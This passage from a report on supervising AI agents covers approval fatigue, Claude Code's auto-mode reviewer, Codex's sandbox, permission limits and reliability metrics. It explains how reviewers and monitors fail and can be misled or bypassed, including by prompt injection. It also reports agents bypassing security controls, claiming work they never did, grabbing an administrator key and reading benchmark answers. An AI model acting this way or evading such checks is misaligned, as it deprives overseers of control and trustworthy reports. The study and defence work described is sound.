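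Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose change the interface. Some deliberately make approval take more effort, for example by requiring users to record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, choose between several options, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Others save users' attention for decisions that need it. The agent could complete a unit of work and then show all the changes together, while software checks properties that require no judgment. Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to provide breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI.

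Interfaces could also measure how well people are supervising. If someone's review time falls while their approval rate stays the same, their attention may be fading. A more direct test is to plant known errors, called canaries, and see whether the user catches them. Using Anthropic's method as a routine check in this way would give an organisation its own catch rate, so it wouldn't have to rely on one from paid testers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without supervising any better.

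It is unclear how well the full set of remedies would work for agents. Friction slows users down, and early evidence suggests that they like systems less when the design reduces their overreliance. People may also start giving stock answers to a question that once made them think, after they have seen it many times. Friction therefore seems best suited to a few consequential actions.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

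- **People will adapt.** On this view, users will learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Experienced Claude Code users do interrupt more often, which gives the objection some support. But the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who knew about past incidents were no more careful.
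- **Better tools will solve it.** Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that explanations still need an attentive reader and that tools can't fix a badly organised job. The results from Hossain and colleagues fit both positions. Better prompts more than halved unsafe approvals, yet people with the best prompt still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.
- **Better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the approvals of worn-out users could make things worse. A better-behaved agent would at least propose fewer dangerous actions, which reduces harm even if people catch no larger a share. It would also give them less reason to stay alert, which is Bainbridge's irony again.

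### The failures users expect to miss

The experiments so far tested failures that researchers had chosen. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) started from users' complaints instead. They collected 163,487 posts made from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. A language model identified 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. The researchers sorted these failures into 23 kinds and called the list MANDATE.

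The most common complaint, at 15% of reported failures, was that an agent kept running without making progress. The next most common were ignoring an explicit instruction (13%) and departing from the expected course of the work, such as a plan the user had approved (12%). Agents took a consequential step without asking in 4% of reported failures and bypassed a security control in about 1%. These shares of complaints are weak evidence of how often each failure happens, because people tend to post about what annoys or surprises them.

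Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios based on the posts. Each person rated five kinds of failure on how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Users generally expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Users rated bypassing a security control as the most serious failure. It was also among the failures they expected to miss, along with agents handing too much authority to other agents and agents reporting work they never did.

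Users see an agent's flattery directly, but the only sign that it disabled a security check may be in a log nobody reads. Thirteen of 16 people said they had experienced excessive flattery, while five of 17 said they had experienced a bypassed security control. People can report only the failures they noticed, so some of the other 12 may have had a security control bypassed without knowing it.

The study asked participants how hard failures were to notice but didn't test whether they could notice them. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and most participants were software engineers or researchers. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the correlation. People who had never experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it as both more serious and harder to notice than people who had experienced it. The failures rated most serious were also among those that the fewest participants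 had experienced, so most of their ratings came from people imagining them. A stronger test would be to plant each kind of failure in real tasks and count how many users noticed it.

The most common longer-term remedy participants proposed for a failure was to give the agent different instructions (36% of those proposed), even though ignored instructions were the second most common complaint on Reddit. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Permissions enforced by the harness still hold when the agent ignores its instructions and the user has stopped reading the approval prompts.

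## Can automatic checks and fixed limits do better than human approval?

When people stop reading permission prompts, a developer can have a second model approve actions, or restrict what the agent can access so that fewer actions need approval. Claude Code and Codex now offer both. A second model can check whether an action fits the user's request, which a fixed limit such as a sandbox cannot do, but it will sometimes be wrong.

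### Inside Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its own agents went too far. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). Claude listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The request was vague and the deletion was irreversible. Anthropic designed auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer approves actions in place of the user, to block commands like this.

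Most actions never reach the reviewer. The harness lets Claude read files and edit files in the project folder without a check, since developers can usually undo such edits through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most changes outside the folder go to the reviewer. According to Anthropic's product documentation (*permission modes*), the reviewer is normally Claude Sonnet 5, even if a different Claude model is doing the work.

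Before each check, the harness removes everything the agent has written about its reasons. Otherwise the agent might persuade the reviewer by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. The harness also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. The reviewer sees only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the actions themselves, so it lacks some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

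The check has two stages. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews that action again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the second stage raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

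By default, the reviewer blocks several dozen kinds of action, including sending sensitive data outside the project, mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems and overwriting a project's shared history (force-pushing). Anthropic says that loose permission does not lift a block. If a user writes "you can force-push" without naming the branch, the action stays blocked. Users can also add limits in conversation, such as "don't push". But the reviewer rereads the conversation at every check, so such a limit can disappear when the harness condenses a long session to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the harness enforces in every mode.

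The agent receives the reason for each block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the permission prompts return, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If nobody answers, the action does not run and the agent continues with other work. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A reviewer that can only allow or block actions cannot answer those questions for the user.

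Auto mode is now the built-in default for Claude Code's terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that most other Claude apps would follow. Claude's browser extension already used the same mechanism by then. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the reviewer checks steps such as opening a new website or typing into a page against the user's original request. 9to5Mac reports that Claude still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data.

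The safety figures Anthropic published with the change cover only Claude Code. A coding project usually has a version history to go back to, but a submitted web form does not, so the same miss could do more harm in the other apps.

### Codex puts the sandbox first

OpenAI built its equivalent around a fixed limit. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex starts with no network access, and that on a user's own machine the operating system typically confines it to the current project folder. In its standard mode, Codex has to ask the user before it does anything outside this sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a separate agent answers these requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that this mode does not change the sandbox.

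In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, this arrangement rarely involved a person. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user answered three requests rather than 720.

On artificial test cases, the reviewer blocked 90.3% of overeager actions. It also blocked 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included attacks that delete or tamper with data, the rate fell to 90.2%, though they considered many of the additional missed attacks too minor to block. They also report that testers misled the reviewer, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees.

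OpenAI's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox. The sandbox lets Codex change files in the project folder, so Codex can ruin them without review. Claude Code's reviewer also skips ordinary edits in the folder, but it checks shell commands that would destroy files there. The two companies tested their reviewers differently, so their catch rates don't show which one is better.

### How much harm does the reviewer prevent?

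In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Its catch rate, unlike the testers', did not fall in longer sessions.

The large number of testers makes the 89% look more precise than it is. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. A model usually makes the same decision when it gets the same command twice, so 1,053 trials with ten commands would reveal little more about the reviewer than one trial of each.

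The reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real cases, which are closer to what users face. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. These results come from an earlier version that used an older model as the reviewer, so the current miss rate may be lower.

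Outside testing helped Anthropic improve the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo repeated the test on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The reviewer now caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This may slightly overstate the improvement, because Anthropic had seen some of the attacks. If the reviewer had initially missed 12% of the withheld attacks, it would still miss nearly 8% of them after the changes. Neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the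 attacks to find the reviewer's weak points.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also took real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had consented to this use of their data, and had a model grade them for harm. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

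These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, 60 of which involve serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,500 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two are equally safe. The distortion could also run the other way, making auto mode safer than the published figures suggest.

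The two groups of sessions may also have differed from the start. Auto mode was opt-in at the time, and some users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advised. Many manual users had also written broad rules that let commands run without a prompt, which auto mode ignores, so part of the difference may come from harmful commands that no person reviewed. The production data fit the claim that auto mode is safer than the way people actually use prompts, but only randomly assigning users to the two modes could separate the reviewer's effect from these other factors.

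### What a second check adds

People and the reviewer both miss things, but in Anthropic's experiment, having a person answer every prompt as well would have raised the reviewer's catch rate by about half a percentage point. Both judged the same 1,053 commands. The reviewer missed 116, and testers had blocked 6 of those, so together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught the same 13.6% of the reviewer's misses as of everything else. That would have been about 16 commands, for a combined catch rate of 90.5%:

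1 − (0.110 × 0.864) = 0.905

The testers caught only 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The commands that got past the reviewer seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. If the 143 commands the testers caught had included all 116 that the reviewer missed, nothing would have got through. So the value of a second layer depends on the share of the first layer's misses that it catches, which can be very different from its overall catch rate.

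The variety of the commands is unknown, which matters here too. If Anthropic used ten commands equally often and the reviewer always missed one of them, that command alone would account for about 105 of the 116 misses. The 5% would then mostly reflect how confusing people found that command.

A person and a model may make the same mistakes because the person reading a prompt and the model reading the proposed action see much the same text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a standard command to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. In one project the command does that, but in another the project's build file makes it delete the source code and its history. A person or model that sees only the command has to give the same answer in both cases.

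Their system, Caper, gives the second check different information. It runs each command in a sandbox, records the effects, and shows a reviewing model a short report of them. If the model rejects the effects, Caper restores the state from before the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that destroyed protected files. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of them, while each of six existing systems did so in at least 35%. Caper blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six systems was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's reviewer, so its result isn't a fair score for the product. Wu, Chen and colleagues also built the benchmark around the kind of hidden harm that Caper was meant to catch. And Caper has to switch off the network while it tries out a command, because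 it can't take back data that has left the machine.

Adding people to auto mode as it stands would do even less about misses, because only the actions that the reviewer blocks reach them. Users can approve some of these, which corrects false alarms, but an action that the reviewer wrongly allows runs without their approval.

### Limits that don't depend on judgment

A fixed limit can stop an action that every reviewer has approved. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, compared written rules with a gate that blocked forbidden requests. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents broke the rules in only 4 of 60 runs. When the gate was in place, it blocked requests in 5 of 90 steps. In one of these, an agent tried to purge a calendar with every credential it could find, including an administrator's key from a backup file, and the gate blocked it seven times.

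What a limit guarantees depends on what it restricts:

| Limit | Guarantee, if set up correctly | Cost | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent cannot reach anything outside | Somebody has to configure each new file, site or service | Damage to whatever is inside |
| Scoped credential | The agent has only the powers that come with its key | Work stops when a task needs another power | Misuse of those powers |
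| Spending cap | Losses from spending cannot exceed the cap | Larger legitimate purchases need a person | Bad purchases below the cap |
| Keeping untrusted content away from consequential actions | Text from outsiders cannot redirect those actions | Tasks that depend on such text may fail | Mistakes in the user's request or the agent's plan |

An AI travel agent with a spending cap of 500 dollars and a key that works on only one booking site could still spend 480 dollars on a non-refundable room in the wrong city. The booking would break neither limit, and the traveller was right to let the agent book a room. Fixed limits contain the damage, but the user still depends on the agent's judgment within them.

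The last row of the table describes designs such as CaMeL, whose code Google Research has released. One part of the system plans the task before it reads any outside content, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't add a step to the plan. The harness tracks where each value in an action came from, so a rule can forbid payments to an account number that came from an untrusted document.

This protection can also block correct actions. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that had to read a landlord's notice and raise a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. CaMeL refused the correct change, presumably because the new amount came from a document that an outsider could have written. Progent, which writes a list of permitted actions for each task, allowed the correct amount but would also have allowed 0.01. Auto mode, which relies on a model's judgment, allowed 1,200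 and refused the wrong amounts it was asked about, so it did better than both sets of rules in this test.

That result didn't hold across the whole test. Sharma and colleagues took 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and offered each defence actions that the task didn't need. They then calculated the share that it would have allowed, counting irreversible actions and payments much more heavily than harmless ones. They also measured how many ordinary tasks an agent completed with and without each defence:

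| Defence | Unneeded access left open | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 30% | 92% | 89% |
| AC4A (permissions written once per task) | 11% | 86% | 51% |
| Progent | 10% | 88% | 88% |
| CaMeL | 9% | 87% | 65% |

Auto mode left about three times as much unneeded access open as the others but interfered with little ordinary work. CaMeL and AC4A were much stricter but interfered with much more of it. Progent was nearly as strict as CaMeL without reducing the number of tasks completed overall, so a strict defence doesn't have to make an agent less useful. The comparison with auto mode is rough, because the agent refused to propose some of the test actions and the researchers could score auto mode only on the rest. Language models also wrote the permissions for Progent and AC4A and the plans for CaMeL, and the harness enforces any mistakes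 in them along with the rest.

Other limits are less reliable than they seem. Claude Code's deny rules match the text of a command, and Anthropic says that in one optional mode Claude can run commands in forms that the rules don't recognise. A deny rule against publishing code is therefore weaker than a credential without permission to publish, which prevents publishing however the agent writes the command.

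Many of the rules people want can't be turned into fixed limits. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in CLAUDE.md files, the standing instructions that Claude Code reads. An automatic classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and checks by human annotators suggested that the true share was well below that. A permission rule can block a folder or a web address, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because permission patterns don't inspect content. A reviewing model can at least try to apply such a rule.

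Claude Code increasingly mixes the two approaches. Its sandboxed commands have no network access by default, but Claude can name the sites that a command needs. If the reviewer approves, the harness allows that one command to reach those sites. This saves the user a lot of configuration, but the boundary again depends partly on a model's judgment.

### Reducing access and reviewing by hand

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, welcomed auto mode as better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have run. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Although no attack succeeded against auto mode in a test Anthropic commissioned, he wanted more independent confirmation. He gave the example of a software package whose setup instructions look routine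 but lead the agent to run a second package that steals data. He couldn't see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. The agent's command doesn't show what the package will do, which is the same difficulty that Wu, Chen and colleagues describe.

Willison proposes finding productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A coding agent, for example, might work on a copy of the project that contains no customer data or working passwords. Theft of those files would then do much less harm, even if the reviewer missed it. The approach suits an email assistant less well, because its job is to read private messages and write to other people. Willison also notes that the latest models have become good at getting through firewalls, so the sandbox needs testing too.

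When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It had just reported a human catch rate of 13.6%, so the advice assumes that a developer who knows a database and checks one planned change to it will do better than a paid tester answering many prompts about somebody else's code. That assumption is reasonable, but nobody has published a catch rate for this kind of careful review.

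Human approval works only if it is rarely requested. Claude Code's "ask" rules can help by bringing up a permission prompt for chosen commands, even in auto mode. A team could require a person's approval for every change to its live database and leave everything else to the automatic reviewer and the sandbox, so that prompts would again be rare enough for people to read.

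## How reliable are agents, and how is reliability measured?

The less often a person checks an agent's actions, the more the outcome depends on how the agent behaves on its own. Developers usually describe that behaviour with an average success rate, the share of test tasks that the agent completes. But users also need to know which tasks it fails, whether it would fail them again, and how bad the failures are. Reliability covers these questions. A reliable agent performs consistently, robustly and predictably, and its failures are limited in severity.

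### The arithmetic of repetition

Two expense agents might each handle 90% of claims correctly but fail in different ways. One mishandles every claim that includes a foreign receipt, which is one claim in ten, and gets the rest right. The other has a one in ten chance of mishandling any claim. An employer using the first agent could send claims with foreign receipts to a person and leave the rest unchecked. With the second agent, someone would have to check every claim to find the errors.

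Both agents get the same score on a single run over many claims, but repeated runs show how they differ. The measure pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on any claim, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The patchy agent succeeds every time on 90% of claims and never on the rest, so its pass^8 is still 90%.

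A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It favours the erratic agent, which will almost certainly get any given claim right at least once in eight tries. This is reasonable for code that comes with tests, since running them shows which attempt worked, but a traveller can't file eight versions of a claim to find out which one is right.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, a customer service simulation. Zhu and Cai cite it as evidence that an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable when it must succeed every time.

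Errors also compound within a task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and needs 100 correct steps in a row, finishes only about 37% of its tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, compared this to compound interest, using the example of a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps. Simple multiplication would put the chance of success in his example at practically zero.

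That calculation assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent, which is too pessimistic for an agent that observes the results of its actions. If it noticed and repaired nine in ten errors, it would finish about 90% of the 100-step tasks. Recovering from errors can therefore matter more than a small improvement in accuracy.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The most detailed attempt to measure all this comes from a group at Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics, each with a score from 0 to 1:

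| Dimension | What it asks about an agent | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changes that shouldn't matter? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
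| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, harm severity |

The robustness scores are the simplest. Each is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that normally completes 75% of tasks and scores 0.84 for reworded instructions completes about 63% when someone phrases the same requests differently. The framework covers ordinary variation and accidents, but not deliberate attacks such as prompt injection.

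**Outcome consistency** compares repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, the task's score is

(2*p* − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A success rate of 0.9 gives 0.8², or 0.64. A rate of 0.5 gives 0, because the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An agent that always fails scores 1, since anyone can predict what it will do. The patchy expense agent would therefore get a perfect score and the erratic one 0.64, although both are right 90% of the time.

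**Calibration** is the match between an agent's confidence and its results. The researchers group tasks by how confident the agent said it was and find the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. They then add up the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of tasks, and subtract the total from 1 to get the calibration score. Suppose an expense agent reports 90% confidence on 60 claims and gets 54 (90%) right, a gap of zero. On another 40 claims, it reports 70% confidence but gets 16 (40%) right, a gap of 0.3. The weighted total is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so its calibration score is 0.88.

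An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still unhelpful. If it is right on 70% of claims and reports 70% confidence on every one, its calibration is 1, but the traveller can't tell which claims to check. Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination by penalising the squared difference between confidence and result on each task.

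**Safety** is 1 minus a measure of risk, which multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by how severe the average violation is:

risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 tasks, with 12 low, 6 medium and 2 high violations. The average severity is 0.4, so the risk is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 and the safety score is 1 − 0.008 = 0.992.

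Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an average would hide rare disasters. If this agent scored 0.8 on each of the other dimensions, adding safety as a fourth would give an overall score of 0.848. Eliminating all 20 violations, including the 2 severe ones, would raise the score to only 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues want organisations to treat safety as a separate condition that an agent must meet, however well it scores on the other dimensions.

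The safety score still has a weaker version of the same problem. An agent with eight high-severity violations and no others would also score 0.992, despite having four times as many high-severity violations. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent would need to see the number of violations at each severity level.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, using files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, where an agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

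Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also had a model reword the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They made tools fail, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and a separate model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's fixed set of tools gives agents fewer ways to go wrong. The Princeton group's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results may not hold for the newest agents.

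The tracker's scores show where agents differ:

| Measure | Lowest of the 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.99 |

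Consistency lagged, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. This variation can be harmless, or even useful when an agent has to work around an obstacle, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

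Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying which tasks it had got wrong.

If an agent with poor discrimination decides for itself when to stop and ask, it will ask about the wrong things. The researchers measured confidence only after each task, so agents might be better or worse at judging a single action in advance. Still, the low scores are another reason to let the harness decide when to ask about consequential actions.

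Most agents handled tool faults almost perfectly, but rewording an instruction could lower their success rate considerably. The fault test was fairly gentle. According to the published procedure, the test software made one call in five fail, then retried each failed call up to three times. By the procedure's probabilities, agents had to deal with a fault in only about one call in 50. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would handle long outages.

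Newer models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But on the tracker, nine of the 15 agents have a harm score below 0.5, which means their average violation was weighted more heavily than a medium one, so some of those violations must have been severe.

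### Has reliability really lagged?

Reliability improves less than accuracy between the least and most accurate agents on the tracker. The task failure rate falls by about three quarters (from 83% to 20%), while the distance from perfect reliability falls by about half (from 0.31 to 0.15). The gap looks larger in the raw scores, where the most accurate agent completes nearly five times as many tasks as the least accurate one but is only 23% more reliable overall. However, the two scales aren't directly comparable.

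The metrics are also less independent of accuracy than Rabanser and colleagues intend. An agent that is right 90% of the time cannot score below 0.64 for outcome consistency, even if its failures are completely random, whereas one that is right half the time can score zero. Very inaccurate agents also benefit. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the others, mostly because it fails so regularly. The Brier score depends on accuracy too. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time. Part of the small gain in reliability may therefore just reflect the gain in accuracy, which would support the claim that reliability has lagged.

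Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. A task that an agent completes half the time should have a consistency score of zero, but five attempts often lean toward success or failure by chance, so the average score over many such tasks would be 0.2. The researchers also minimized randomness in the models where they could control it, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate agents' reliability in normal use.

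The measurements have needed correcting. The February preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, until four readers pointed this out. *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, had reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%, considerably lower than the corrected scores, though the two sets of models also differ. The group then found that agents could read the answers to GAIA questions in a file, and that many had gone straight to websites that host the answers. It removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites.

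An outside review on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, makes other criticisms. Equal weights don't suit every use, since a bank would care more about broken rules than about variable running costs. Self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the question, and nobody has established how reliable the judging model is. Some metrics may also be correlated, in which case the overall score would count the same property twice. The review still strongly recommends the paper. Its criticisms mostly concern the overall score, which a deployer can avoid relying on by looking at the separate metrics that matter for the job.

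Rabanser and colleagues answer a more basic objection, that agents will be reliable once they are accurate enough, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. They argue that high-stakes work without supervision would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the nature of the remaining failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track for that. An agent that does 100 tasks a day would fail about once every ten days at 99.9% accuracy, and about once in nearly three years at 99.999%.

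They also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in three years. But they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is plausible, but the study can't test it because no agent in it was close to 99%.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what happens to its output. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful if a person reviews its drafts, but it would be a poor choice for issuing refunds unattended. OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, once made a purchase without the confirmation it was supposed to ask for. Rabanser and colleagues argue that testing compliance and consistency could have revealed such flaws before release. They argue this in hindsight, however,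 and a test only reveals a rare failure if it includes enough trials of the right kind.

### Half the time or four times in five

The length of task an agent can handle also depends on the success rate required. Kwa and colleagues introduced a common measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% time horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. Zhu and Cai value the measure but point out that its tasks are comparatively clean and that many deployments require more than 50% success.

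OpenAI's estimates for its own research agents give a rough idea of how much shorter. The agents succeed on an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the odds of success (successes per failure) fall from about 0.85 to 0.54, or by more than a third, when the length doubles.

If the odds fell at that rate for tasks of every length, an agent that completed eight-hour tasks half the time would complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about half a minute. That last figure is too far outside OpenAI's data to be taken literally, but it shows why an agent can complete long tasks in a benchmark and still need checking on short ones.

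### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Safety-critical industries aim for much lower failure rates. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They put the target for the strictest level of IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, at a dangerous-failure probability of about 1 in 100,000.

The agent with the best compliance score on Princeton's tracker broke a rule in about 1% of tasks. Comparing this with aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is misleading, because that figure is for plane crashes per flight hour, while the agent's rate is for violations such as skipping an identity check during a customer-service task. An agent that can only draft emails may have no way to cause a catastrophe, whatever its error rate.

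The targets also apply to systems that engineers can build from less reliable parts. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together once in a billion times. Developers of agents can't assume this independence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and warns against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. Anthropic's testers and its automatic reviewer also tended to miss the same commands.

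Compared with aircraft, agents most clearly lack a precise reliability claim to test. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to agents. An agent can reach the right result by a forbidden route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Its operating conditions are also hard to state, because it can encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and its surroundings keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues offer their metrics as a first step while researchers work on firmer definitions.

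Pan and colleagues are more optimistic about using the established methods now, provided that the developer narrows its reliability claim. The developer has to define failure, state the conditions of use and supply evidence from the exact configuration in use. For an expense agent, the conditions might be expense claims under 2,000 dollars with receipts in three languages. If the employer replaced the model or the expense software, the evidence might no longer apply, and the employer would have to retest whatever the change could affect.

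Incident counts from actual use also need a measure of exposure, meaning how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues show this with 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving cars tested by four companies in California left autonomous mode. Without the miles driven, these counts are not failure rates and can rank the companies wrongly. Even with mileage included, an apparent improvement at Waymo could not be distinguished from random variation once the analysis allowed for how unevenly the events occurred. For agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or numbers of tool calls. A company that reports ten incidents last year and five this year has not shown that its agent is safer unless it also reports how much the agent was used in each year.

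### Recovering from failure

For systems that act on the world or keep a memory, Pan and colleagues add two dimensions to the Princeton framework, both close to what users mean by control. Recoverability is whether people or software can detect a failure, stop it, and reverse or contain its effects. Governability is whether people can audit and constrain an agent's decisions over time.

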